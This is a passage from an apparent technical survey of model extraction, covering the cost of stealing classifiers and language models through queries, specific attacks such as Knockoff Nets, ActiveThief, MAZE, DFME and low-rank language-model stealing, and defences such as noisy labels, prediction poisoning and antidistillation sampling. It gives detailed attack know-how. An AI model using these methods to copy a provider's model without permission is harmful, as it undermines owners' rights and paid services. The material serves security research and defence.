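Against altered teachers, the accuracy of an attacker who made extra queries fell towards that of one who made none, and sometimes below it. The drop was smaller on MNLI when the extra queries were Wikipedia sentences or strings of real words. Both kinds of query share many common words with the training data, so the teacher was often confident about them and gave its original answer.

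However, the altered teachers also gave false answers to genuine inputs. At temperature 2, the CIFAR-10 results were:

| Threshold | Genuine test images treated as unfamiliar | Altered teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% |

Some of the harm to students at the higher thresholds may therefore have come from wrong answers about familiar pictures. Shafran and colleagues say that low thresholds, which leave the teacher useful, barely affect the attacker. They present the altered teachers as a way to measure what attacks depend on, not as a defence.

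They also estimated how often random inputs would count as familiar, using a threshold of 90%. On the CIFAR-10 teacher, 59% of random images counted as familiar at the ordinary temperature of 1, but only 0.00001% did at temperature 2. The images were equally random in both cases, so the estimate depends more on how the researchers scale the teacher's confidence than on how rare realistic inputs are.

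### The price of 60,000 labels

If the teacher is only a labelling service, an attacker should compare its price with that of other labellers. Shafran and colleagues treat an attack as worthwhile when

n(p + c) > n_a(p_a + c_a).

The left side shows the owner's costs, where n is the number of examples, p is the price of a label and c is the cost of collecting an input. The right side shows the same quantities for the attacker.

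The paper sets the collection cost for CIFAR-10 to zero because anyone can gather such pictures from the internet. Labelling all 60,000 would cost $2,400 at Amazon's price of $0.04 each, or $2,000 at Google's rates. The paper uses $2,400 in its calculation but attributes it to Google. Using Google's $2,000 instead would lower the break-even prices by a sixth.

The first attack is data-free (it uses only generated inputs) and takes 20 million queries, so it saves money only if each query costs less than $2,400/20,000,000 = $0.00012. The second uses 3,000 in-distribution pictures, 5% of the data, and breaks even at $2,400/3,000 = $0.80 per query.

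The $0.80 figure makes the second attack look better than it is, because the attacker gets a much less accurate model than the owner. The owner's $2,400 pays for labels that produced a teacher with 95.54% accuracy, whereas even an attacker with twice as much data (10%) reached only 79.21%. Someone who already has 3,000 pictures could instead pay Amazon $120 to label them and, according to the paper's results, get an equally good student. The relevant limit is therefore $0.04 per query.

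But actual query prices can be far below that limit. Chandrasekaran and colleagues listed a price of $0.0001 per prediction for Amazon. At that price, labelling the 3,000 pictures would cost $0.30, and the 20 million queries would cost $2,000, slightly less than human labels for the whole data set. At Microsoft's price of $0.0005, the 20 million queries would cost $10,000. These are 2019 prices and may not apply to a large image classifier, but they show that labels from a model can be much cheaper than labels from a person.

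Data-free attacks may also need fewer queries than assumed in the calculation. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) confirms that 20 million is a common number of queries for CIFAR-10 but finds little improvement above 10 million. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 78.5% accuracy with 10,000 artificial pictures. At that number, the break-even price would rise to $0.24. Two earlier attacks that also used only hard labels reached 84.5% and 87.9%, but each needed 8 million queries.

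### When querying the teacher is worthwhile

The low-budget result partly supports Shafran and colleagues. Although the attackers had no CIFAR-10 pictures, they had a great deal of prior knowledge about photographs from an image generator that could draw the ten classes and a student already trained on ImageNet. But both were free to download, so an attacker's dependence on good data doesn't always make an attack expensive.

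Choosing queries well can still save money when the available data is imperfect. With artificial pictures, 10,000 queries chosen by active learning gave a better student than 45,000 unselected ones (78.5% compared with 77.1%). The benefit was smaller with 1,000 or 5,000 queries, probably because the early students weren't good enough to identify useful pictures. Yet 1,000 random CIFAR-10 pictures gave a better student (82.3%) than either the 10,000 or the 45,000 artificial ones.

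The cost comparison changes most when inputs are easy to get but correct labels are not. CIFAR-10 is an unusually poor target for extraction because almost anyone can label its images. Shafran and colleagues accept that medical data is different. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 unlabelled scans, and labelling each one costs $5 with a specialist or $0.10 with a commercial model. The specialist's labels would cost $50,000 and the model's $1,000. A student model trained on the commercial model's labels would also copy some of its mistakes, but the clinic might accept that for a fiftieth of the price.

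The formula also omits the cost of developing and training the teacher, although the paper lists training as one of the owner's main expenses. This omission matters little for a small image classifier. But if the teacher took years of experiments or a great deal of computation, the owner may have spent most of the money finding out how to produce good answers. The attacker pays to train a student but not for the owner's failed attempts. Cheap labels from elsewhere wouldn't replace such a teacher if the labelers can't do the task.

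Shafran and colleagues leave out attackers who want fidelity. These attackers can't replace the teacher with other labellers, because true labels don't show where the teacher is wrong. Querying the teacher may not be enough for them either. Oliynyk and colleagues compared how well students learned a teacher's correct and incorrect answers, using 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and students with the same architecture as the teacher. For the ResNet-34 teacher with 93.6% accuracy, the student matched 98.4% of the correct answers on test images but only 21.1% of the incorrect ones. The student was also more accurate than the teacher, at 96.7%. For the other two teachers, students reproduced 44% and 51% of the mistakes.

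## Distillation and active-learning methods used to copy neural networks

Most attacks that copy neural networks are adapted from methods designed for cooperative settings. These methods relied on things an outsider lacks, such as a pool of in-distribution inputs or the teacher's gradients, so attackers had to find substitutes. Nearly all the papers test their attacks on a teacher that returns its unaltered output for every query.

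### Knockoff Nets

Pool-based active learning normally uses a pool of inputs like those the student will later classify. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, describe their attack as pool-based active learning, except that the learner chooses the pool without knowing the teacher's data and a model supplies the labels instead of a person.

In one experiment, four teacher networks classified everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of diabetic eye disease, and returned a probability for every class. Teachers and students both started from parameters trained on ImageNet. Using 60,000 random ImageNet pictures as queries, the students reached 82–96% of their teachers' accuracy. The student copying the bird classifier scored 68.0%, compared with its teacher's 76.5%, although only about 1% of the bird species had a matching category in ImageNet.

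The researchers also tried an adaptive strategy, which uses the category labels that come with the pool, such as "dog". The learner picks a category, queries some of its pictures and computes a reward. If the reward is above the recent average, the learner becomes more likely to pick that category again. There are three possible rewards:

- Certainty is the gap between the teacher's two highest probabilities.
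- Diversity favours classes that the teacher has rarely predicted in recent answers.
- Loss is high when the student's prediction differs from the teacher's answer.

The certainty reward favors pictures that the teacher classifies confidently, almost the reverse of uncertainty sampling, which selects inputs the student is uncertain about. When the pool is unsuitable, the learner first has to find relevant pictures, and a confident answer from the teacher suggests that a picture resembles the teacher's training data. The reward didn't work for the eye-disease teacher, which was confident about every picture.

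The table compares the two strategies after 60,000 queries. The larger pool contained 2.2 million pictures, including the teachers' own training data.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, adaptive | Larger pool, random | Larger pool, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 76.6% | 82.7% |
| Birds | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% | 68.3% | 74.7% |
| Indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% | 68.3% | 76.3% |
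| Eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% | 48.9% | 48.3% |

Adaptive selection helped most when the pool contained the teacher's training pictures. In that case, 10,000 selected queries to the bird teacher worked as well as 60,000 random ones. When the pool contained only ImageNet, adaptive selection improved the students of three teachers by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points but made the eye-disease student worse. The paper nevertheless describes the improvement as consistent across all four. Much of the benefit seems to have come from finding in-distribution data, which is consistent with Shafran and colleagues' argument.

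*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) retested the attack, also assuming that the service returns every probability. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack still worked with a different student architecture, provided both models started from pretrained parameters. Knockoff Nets remains a common baseline, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two extraction procedures.

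### ActiveThief

*ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) applied standard selection rules to public data without using category labels. The data pools contained 120,000 small ImageNet images and 89,000 samples of Wikipedia text. In the main experiments, the teachers returned only hard labels and the students had the same architecture as their teachers.

The learner starts with a random set of queries and trains a student on the answers. The student then predicts a label for every input left in the pool, and a selection rule uses those predictions to pick the next batch of queries. The learner trains a new student from scratch on all the answers so far, and the cycle repeats. It usually ran for ten rounds.

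Besides random selection, the researchers tried uncertainty sampling by entropy and K-center, a diversity method. K-center picks the input whose predicted probabilities are farthest from those of any input already queried. For images, they also tried DFAL, which estimates how close each image is to the student's decision boundary by calculating the smallest change that would make the student switch classes. It then picks the images that need the smallest change. The calculation uses only the student, so it requires no queries. A fifth method used DFAL to make a shortlist and K-center to remove near-duplicates.

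These are the rates at which students agreed with their teachers on test data after 20,000 queries:

| Teacher's task | Random | Uncertainty | K-center | Entire pool queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.9% | 96.8% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 71.4% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 79.5% | 80.1% | 83.6% | 93.7% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 79.5% | 81.2% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
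| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 74.7% | 81.8% | 80.2% | 86.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 82.8% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 90.1% |

The gain of 7 points on long film reviews is probably partly luck. Random selection scored 78.8% there with 15,000 queries, 74.7% with 20,000 and 80.7% with 25,000, so its results varied by several points for reasons unrelated to the number of queries. Most of the other gains in the table are smaller than that variation. Uncertainty sampling was worse than random selection in 6 of the 15 comparisons on pictures. In every comparison, at least one rule beat random selection, but an attacker wouldn't know in advance which one.

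Getting probabilities (soft labels) from the teacher instead of hard labels helped more than selecting better queries. With 10,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 teacher, the best selection rule raised agreement from 63.8% to 64.2%, and switching to soft labels then raised it to 77.3%. For traffic signs, the best rule added 5 points and soft labels added another 14. Shafran and colleagues found much smaller benefits from soft labels with in-distribution queries, whereas both query pools here were out-of-distribution.

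### Semi-supervised extraction

An active learner makes little use of the inputs that it decides not to query. Semi-supervised learning also trains on unlabelled inputs, and Jagielski and colleagues used one such method, MixMatch, for extraction. In its original setting, MixMatch combines a few human labels with many unlabelled pictures:

1. The student predicts the class of several altered versions of an unlabelled picture, such as shifted or mirrored copies.
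2. The algorithm averages the predictions and sharpens the average, giving more weight to the most likely class. The result serves as a guessed label.
3. It blends random pairs of pictures, along with their labels, and trains the student on the blends.

For extraction, the teacher supplies the few real labels, and the rest of the method stays the same. With 250 queries to a CIFAR-10 teacher, ordinary training produced a student with about 53% accuracy, while MixMatch produced one with about 88%. Ordinary training needed 4,000 queries to reach about 87%.

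The method reduces the number of queries but not the need for data, because the unlabelled pictures also came from CIFAR-10. It also does not depend on anything special about the teacher, so 250 human labels, which would cost about $10, should produce a similarly accurate student.

### Generators that search for disagreement

A learner with no suitable images has to generate its own queries, and random noise often fails. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) used noise to train a student that was more than 84% accurate on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. But in *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) queried a CIFAR-10 teacher with noise, and the student was 10% accurate, no better than guessing among ten classes.

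An older attack, JBDA, starts with a few real training pictures and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the student's loss. Kariyappa and colleagues used it with 100 starting pictures and got a CIFAR-10 student with 25% accuracy. According to *D-ADD* (2025), attacks of this type aim to approximate the teacher's decision boundary to make adversarial examples, so low accuracy is to be expected.

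Both new attacks adapt data-free distillation, which engineers developed for cases where the original training data is too large or too confidential to use. A generator, which is a neural network that turns random numbers z into a picture G(z), supplies the inputs. Training alternates between two steps. The student S learns to match the teacher T on the generator's pictures, and the generator learns to make pictures on which they disagree:

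min over S, max over G, of the average of L(T(G(z)), S(G(z))),

where L measures the disagreement. As the student improves on one type of picture, the generator has to find another. This resembles active learning by query synthesis, except that the generator learns which inputs to create instead of following a fixed rule.

Training the student requires only the teacher's answers, but training the generator also requires calculating how changing each pixel would change the disagreement between the student and the teacher. This depends on how the pixel affects both models' outputs. The learner can calculate the effect on the student by backpropagation, but doing the same for the teacher requires the teacher's parameters, which only the owner has.

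### Estimating the gradient from queries

Kariyappa's attack, MAZE, and Truong's, DFME, both estimate the missing gradient by changing the picture slightly and querying the teacher again. For a picture x with d numbers, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/m) Σ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)]/ε · uᵢ,

where u₁ to u_m are random directions of length 1, ε is a small step (0.001 in both papers), and L(x) is the disagreement on x. The fraction approximates the slope of L in direction uᵢ.

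Suppose a picture had only two pixels and the true gradient was (3, 1). In the direction (0.6, 0.8) the slope is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the estimate is 2 × 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16). In the direction (0.8, −0.6) the slope is 1.8, so the estimate is (2.88, −2.16). Either estimate alone is poor, but their average is exactly (3, 1) because the two directions are perpendicular.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so an exact estimate by this method would take 3,073 queries per picture. Directly estimating gradients for the generator's millions of parameters would take far more. Both attacks therefore estimate the gradient for the picture, then backpropagate it through the generator, which the learner owns.

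One iteration costs B(N_G(m + 1) + N_S) queries, where B is the number of pictures in a batch and N_G and N_S are the numbers of generator and student updates. The usual settings were:

| | MAZE | DFME |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures per batch, B | 128 | 256 |
| Random directions, m | 10 | 1 |
| Generator updates, N_G | 1 | 1 |
| Student updates, N_S | 5 | 5 |
| Queries per iteration | 2,048 | 1,792 |
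| Share of queries that train the student | 31% | 71% |
| Total queries | 30 million | 2 million for SVHN, 20 million for CIFAR-10 |

DFME's gradient estimate, which uses a single direction u, is extremely inaccurate, but it never points towards less disagreement. Its inner product with the true gradient g is approximately d(g · u)², which can't be negative. To test whether this mattered, Truong and colleagues randomly reversed half of the estimates, and the CIFAR-10 student never exceeded 20% accuracy.

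The two groups disagree about how many directions are best. To reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. Kariyappa and colleagues found that using fewer than ten made their CIFAR-10 student worse, though fewer directions helped with simpler tasks.

This may be because the attacks use different losses. MAZE uses the KL divergence, whose gradient becomes very small as the student approaches the teacher, so the generator has little to learn from. DFME adds up the absolute differences between the two models' logits. It estimates the teacher's logits by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of the logarithms. This works if the logits average zero, which was almost exactly true of the three architectures that Truong and colleagues checked. On CIFAR-10, their student reached 88.1%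 accuracy with this loss, 76.7% with the KL divergence, and 73.2% when they used the logarithms without subtracting the average.

Kariyappa and colleagues reported that a student trained with MAZE reached 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 million queries to a teacher with 92.3% accuracy. DFME reached the same accuracy with 30 million queries to a 95.5% accurate teacher. However, when Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce MAZE with 20 million queries, their best student was only 45.6% accurate. They worked from the published description because the MAZE team declined to share its code, so they may have missed a detail.

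To measure the effect of estimating gradients, Kariyappa and colleagues also ran MAZE with the teacher's true gradients. When the attack was limited to between 1.25 and 20 million queries, using the true gradients improved accuracy by 3.8% on average. At 30 million queries, the difference was negligible. For these small image classifiers, an attacker can therefore make up for the missing gradients with more queries. The published totals still understate the number of queries needed, because Truong and colleagues didn't count those they used to tune their attack's settings.

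Access to just 100 of the teacher's training pictures reduced the number of queries a version of MAZE needed by a factor of 2 to 24. *MEGEX* (2021) studies services that return gradients as explanations of their answers, in which case the attacker would not need to estimate them.

### Dual Student Networks and later generators

*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* trains two students to avoid estimating the teacher's gradient. Both students learn to match the teacher, while the generator is trained to produce images on which the students disagree. The learner has full access to both students, so it can calculate the generator's gradient exactly.

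The method relies on the triangle inequality, ‖S₁ − S₂‖ ≤ ‖S₁ − T‖ + ‖S₂ − T‖, where S₁ and S₂ are the students' outputs and T is the teacher's. If one student gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3, their errors must add up to at least 0.6, whatever probability the teacher gives. But if both students give 0.9 and the teacher would give 0.1, the generator is not rewarded for making that picture. Query by committee has the same weakness, and this method is essentially a version of it that uses generated inputs.

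Updating the generator requires no queries, so each iteration uses five-sevenths as many as DFME. The method also suits hard labels better. A small change to a picture rarely changes its hard label, so an estimate based on such changes contains little information. The results below are for 2 million queries to the house-number and clothing teachers and 20 million to the others:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | DFME, soft labels | Dual students, soft labels | DFME, hard labels | Dual students, hard labels |
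|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.2% | 95.3% | 95.7% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.8% | 85.2% | 91.2% | 48.9% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.1% | 91.3% | 68.4% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 26.5% | 45.3% | 6.9% | 9.8% |

The comparison slightly favours the dual students, because their accuracy comes from averaging the two students' outputs. Both methods do badly on CIFAR-100. The paper suggests this is because nothing in the generator's objective makes it cover all 100 classes.

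Other methods address this problem directly. According to *MisGUIDE* (2024), DisGUIDE adds a class-diversity term to the generator's loss. According to *CaBaGe* (2024), DFMS trains its generator to imitate real or synthetic images while keeping the student's predicted classes varied, and IDEAL is designed for small query budgets. These methods can also be combined. After DFMS trained a CIFAR-10 student from hard labels, another million queries with the dual-student method raised the student's accuracy from 79.6% to 85.1%.

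*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that MAZE and DFME need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. More recent work has narrowed that gap by not training a generator during the attack. Oliynyk and colleagues used a ready-made image generator and a pretrained student. With 10,000 hard labels on CIFAR-10, they came close to the accuracy that the dual students reached with 20 million, though the teacher models were different.

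### Automata and recurrent networks

Some methods from learning theory are proven to work but often need types of query that commercial services don't offer. Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states and then accepts or rejects the string. The algorithm uses membership queries to check whether the automaton accepts a particular string, and equivalence queries to check whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposal is wrong, the answer includes a string that it misclassifies.

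The learner records the answers in a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. If two rows differ, those beginnings must lead to different states. Suppose the automaton accepts strings with an even number of a's. It accepts the empty string and rejects "a", so the learner needs two states. The row for "aa" matches the row for the empty string, so the learner treats both as leading to the same state. When every row has a matching state, the learner proposes an automaton and uses any counterexample to extend the table. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

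Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a list of internal values. A network can answer membership queries but not equivalence queries. In place of equivalence queries, the researchers grouped the network's internal values into a small number of regions and compared the resulting automaton with the one L* proposed. If the two automata disagreed about a string, the researchers ran the network on it. Either L*'s automaton was wrong and the string was a counterexample, or the regions were too coarse and needed splitting.

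This method found short strings that networks misclassified despite perfect test accuracy, but it needs the network's internal values, which an outsider can't see. An outsider could instead test the proposed automaton on random strings. If it were wrong on 1% of strings, 300 random ones would have a 95% chance of revealing an error. Finding rarer errors would take more queries, and passing the test wouldn't prove that the automaton was correct.

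### Low-rank language models

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) studies models that generate sequences of tokens. For beginnings of a given length, such a model defines a table with a column for each beginning and a row for each possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The table is very large, but its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, may be small. For example, a hidden Markov model moves at random between S hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Its rank is at most S, because a beginning affects what follows only through the probabilities of the S states.

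Liu and Moitra prove that a learner can learn to generate sequences from nearly the same distribution as the teacher if it can make conditional queries, in which it chooses any beginning and receives a random continuation. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank, the sequence length, the number of tokens and the desired precision. Earlier work needed an extra condition on the teacher.

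Their algorithm selects a small set of beginnings and expresses the distribution after any other beginning as a weighted sum of the distributions after the selected ones. Small errors in the weights could grow with each new token, so the algorithm repeatedly corrects its estimate during text generation by solving an optimization problem.

The theorem doesn't show that commercial language models have low rank, but Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) tested a related property in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They used tables of logits instead of probabilities, covering many combinations of prompts and responses, and found that the tables were close to low rank for a range of modern models. This goes beyond the final-layer result of Carlini and colleagues, which concerns only the next token. Golowich and colleagues could also generate a response to one prompt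 by combining a model's outputs for unrelated prompts.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for learning any model that has approximately low logit rank. The learner has to query the model for logits as well as samples, because some models with low logit rank encode problems that researchers believe are hard to learn from random examples alone.

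These methods differ in how closely their queries match what services offer:

| Method | Query it needs | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets, ActiveThief | A label or probabilities for a natural input | Common |
| MAZE, DFME | Precise probabilities for millions of invented pictures | Depends on rounding and price |
| Dual students | Labels for millions of invented pictures | Depends on price |
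| L* | Labels for any string, and a check of the proposed automaton | The check isn't available |
| Liu and Moitra | A random continuation of any chosen beginning | Possible where the service continues raw text, but chat services often restrict it |
| Low logit rank | Logits after any sequence of tokens | Rare in full, as many services return only a few log-probabilities or none |

### Extraction methods used to explain and compress models

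Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described Trepan, an algorithm that queries a neural network and builds a decision tree from its answers. An ordinary tree-building algorithm runs short of data as it divides the examples into smaller groups. Trepan can generate more inputs that fit each branch and have the network label them. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* traces model extraction to later work, from 2017, that also copied neural networks into decision trees to explain them.

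A tree meant to explain a network needs high fidelity, because a tree that corrected the network's mistakes would be a misleading explanation. It also has to be small enough for a person to read, which an attacker has no reason to want. The automata extracted from recurrent networks served a similar purpose by showing what the networks had learned.

Owners also use black-box methods on their own language models, even though they could use the internals. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The students trained only on text. A 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while the same base model trained directly by reinforcement learning solved 47.0%. DeepSeek's licence explicitly lets others distil R1 too.

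A form of on-policy distillation can also work from the teacher's text alone, although on-policy distillation normally needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's own answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model, called a discriminator, to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's. The student writes its own answers and gets a higher reward when the discriminator rates them as more like the teacher's. As in data-free distillation, two networks train against each other, but here the student is the generator and the prompts come from an existing collection. This worked better than fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters came close to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of chat responses.

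## When the model's owner alters or withholds answers

An owner who objects to copying can withhold part of the teacher's output or make some of it wrong. Both also affect paying customers, so the owner needs changes that damage a student's training much more than they damage ordinary use.

### Random errors

The simplest alteration is to return the wrong label with a fixed probability ρ, whatever the input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this can't stop query synthesis when there are two possible labels. Their Proposition 1 concerns a learner that needs q queries to reach an error of ε with confidence 1 − δ when every answer is correct. If the answer to each input is wrong with probability at most ρ, and ρ is below 1/2, an attacker can reach the same error with confidence 1 − 2δ by making

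q × 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ)

queries.

The attacker runs the same learner but sends each query many times and gives the learner the most common answer. The closer ρ is to 1/2, the smaller the majority for the right answer and the more repeats the attacker needs. The logarithm appears because all q majorities have to be right with probability at least 1 − δ. It is enough for each to be wrong with probability at most δ/q, and that probability falls exponentially with the number of repeats.

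Without noise, the researchers had extracted a halfspace with 64 features using 900 queries. With q = 900 and δ = 0.05, the proposition gives these figures, priced at Amazon's $0.0001 per query:

| Probability of a wrong answer, ρ | Repeats of each query | Total queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 122 | 110,000 | $11 |
| 0.25 | 314 | 280,000 | $28 |
| 0.4 | 1,960 | 1.8 million | $176 |
| 0.45 | 7,838 | 7.1 million | $705 |

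These are fairly loose upper limits. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a majority vote, replaces the 8 with a 2, which reduces the total for ρ = 0.4 to about 440,000. Even that is wasteful, because the attacker makes sure of each answer before moving to the next query. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried a learner designed for noisy answers, which splits the problem into smaller ones with fewer dimensions and combines the results. With ρ = 0.4, it extracted the halfspace to the same precision with 36,546 queries, for $3.65.

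No attacker could do much better. An answer that is wrong 40% of the time gives at most 0.029 bits of information, so learning the 850 bits needed to specify the weights takes at least about 29,000 such answers.

Random errors burden honest customers more than the attacker. The attacker needed about 40 times as many queries as without noise, but a customer who wants to be 95% sure of a single label would have to send the input about 65 times. The defence is weaker when there are many classes. If a server with ten classes gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and chooses among the nine wrong classes at random, the right class still appears six times as often as any other, so repeating the query and taking the most common answer will find it.

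Voting over repeated queries works only if the server draws fresh noise each time. If it stores its answer to each input, or calculates the noise from the input itself, it produces the persistent errors that Angluin and colleagues studied. For a halfspace through the origin, the attacker can still get another chance at a correct answer by doubling every feature, which gives a new input with the same true label. For neural networks, the attacker can rarely find a new input that is guaranteed to have the same label.

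### Errors near the boundary

A server can mislead an active learner while keeping most of its answers correct, by making its errors on the inputs such a learner queries. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the teacher's threshold is 0.3. The server draws a new threshold between 0.29 and 0.31 for each query and uses it to answer. Only about one in 200 answers to ordinary queries is wrong. But binary search reaches the uncertain range at its sixth query, and from then on most of the answers it receives are close to random.

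Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed a defence of this type for halfspaces. The server learns a distribution of weight vectors, all of which classify accurately, and draws a new one for each query. In their tests on 15 data sets, a learner's error was typically ten times as large as when the server used a single halfspace, whether or not it added independent noise.

When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried this defence against their query-synthesis learners, the learners failed to recover the halfspace. Most of the inputs they generated were very close to the boundary, where the server's answer was wrong about half the time. For some inputs, the probability of a wrong answer was slightly above one half, so voting would confirm the wrong label and Proposition 1 doesn't apply.

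A passive learner defeated the same defence. Its procedure is simple:

1. Draw inputs in random directions and query their labels.
2. Multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, and add up the results.
3. Scale the sum to length 1 and use it as the student's weight vector.

In the sum, the inputs' components along the boundary tend to cancel out, while their components towards the positive side add up. The server's errors mostly affect inputs close to the boundary, which have only a small component towards the positive side, so the errors change the sum very little.

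The disadvantage is that the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). The passive learner needed at most 10,000 queries to get within 0.1 of the teacher's weights, but about 10 million to get within 0.001. At Amazon's price, those queries would cost $1 and $1,000 respectively. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions, the student trained for $1 would misclassify about 3% of them, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

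Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that an owner may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction. If a classifier gives customers correct labels on ordinary inputs, an attacker who sends such inputs gets correct labels too.

### How errors reduce the benefit of choosing queries

The limits that Dasgupta described for noisy labels also apply to an attacker when the owner alters the answers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Chandrasekaran and colleagues put the number of queries on the order of d(ν + ε)/ε² for a passive learner and dθν²/ε² for an active one, where ν is now the fraction of answers that differ from the teacher's true output. With an additional error ε of 0.001, and leaving out the VC dimension d and the disagreement coefficient θ, the bounds are:

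| Wrong answers, ν | Passive learner | Active learner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11,000 | 100 | 110 |
| 10% | 101,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 40% | 401,000 | 160,000 | 2.5 |

For thresholds on a line θ is 2, so with 40% errors the guaranteed saving from active learning almost disappears.

These bounds allow for errors in the worst possible places. If the server instead flips each label independently with probability ρ, some algorithms learn a halfspace with about d log(1/ε)/(1 − 2ρ)² queries. Random noise therefore multiplies the number of queries an active learner needs by a constant, whereas well-placed errors can remove the logarithmic dependence on 1/ε that makes active learning efficient, though the attacker can still use passive learning.

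### Poisoned probabilities and nasty teachers

Soft labels give the owner more room to mislead, because the server can change the probabilities without changing the top class. In 2019, Orekondy and colleagues, who had developed the Knockoff Nets attack, proposed a defence called prediction poisoning. The server changes its probabilities, within a fixed limit, to turn the student's gradient as far as possible from its original direction. The owner doesn't know the student's parameters, so it calculates the gradient with a substitute network.

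Suppose a student gives a photograph probabilities of 0.4 for "cat", 0.3 for "lynx" and 0.3 for "bus", while the teacher's true output is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training changes the student's three logits in proportion to the differences, (0.2, 0, −0.2), which raises "cat" and lowers "bus". If the server instead returns 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, "cat" is still the top class, but the change is now proportional to (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), which is at right angles to the correct direction.

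The attacker can easily respond by ignoring the probabilities and training on the top class alone. The target is then (1, 0, 0) and the push is (0.6, −0.3, −0.3), only 30 degrees from the correct direction. Shafran and colleagues found that hard labels work almost as well as soft ones when the attacker has plenty of in-distribution data, so poisoned probabilities offer little protection against such an attacker. They are more useful against data-free attacks such as MAZE, which need precise probabilities to estimate gradients.

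In 2021, Ma and colleagues built the deception into the model's training. Their "nasty teacher" learns from true labels, so it stays accurate, but it is also trained to give softened probabilities that differ from those of an ordinary network. It might classify a cat correctly but rate it as more like a bus than a lynx. Students that learned from these probabilities did worse than students trained without a teacher. A year later, *Distilling the Undistillable*, by Jandial and colleagues, presented two training methods that let students learn much more from nasty teachers.

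### Antidistillation sampling

The owner of a language model can also vary the words and intermediate steps an answer uses to reach the same correct conclusion, and some of those steps may teach a student model much less than others. In 2025, Savani and colleagues used this difference in a defence called antidistillation sampling, which changes how the teacher model picks each token.

The owner keeps a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the attacker's. As Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, the server chooses token y with probability proportional to

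p(y)^(1/T) × exp(λΔ(y)),

where p(y) is the teacher's usual probability, T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. The term Δ(y) estimates how much harm the proxy would suffer from training on y:

Δ(y) = [ln q₊(y) − ln q₋(y)]/(2ε).

To calculate Δ(y), the owner first finds the gradient of the proxy's loss on some task, such as school mathematics. The owner then makes two copies of the proxy, moving one a small step ε in the direction that increases this loss and the other the same step in the opposite direction. The probabilities q₊ and q₋ come from these two copies, respectively. If the worse copy gives y a higher probability than the better one, training on y would push the proxy towards the worse copy, so Δ(y) is positive and the server picks y more often.

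For example, let λ = 0.1 and T = 1, and suppose the teacher can output either a harmless token with Δ = 0 or a harmful one with Δ = 10. The defence multiplies the harmful token's weight by e, or about 2.7. This raises an original probability of 0.4 to 0.64, but raises one of 0.01 to only 0.027. The defence therefore has the most effect where the teacher gives more than one token a substantial probability.

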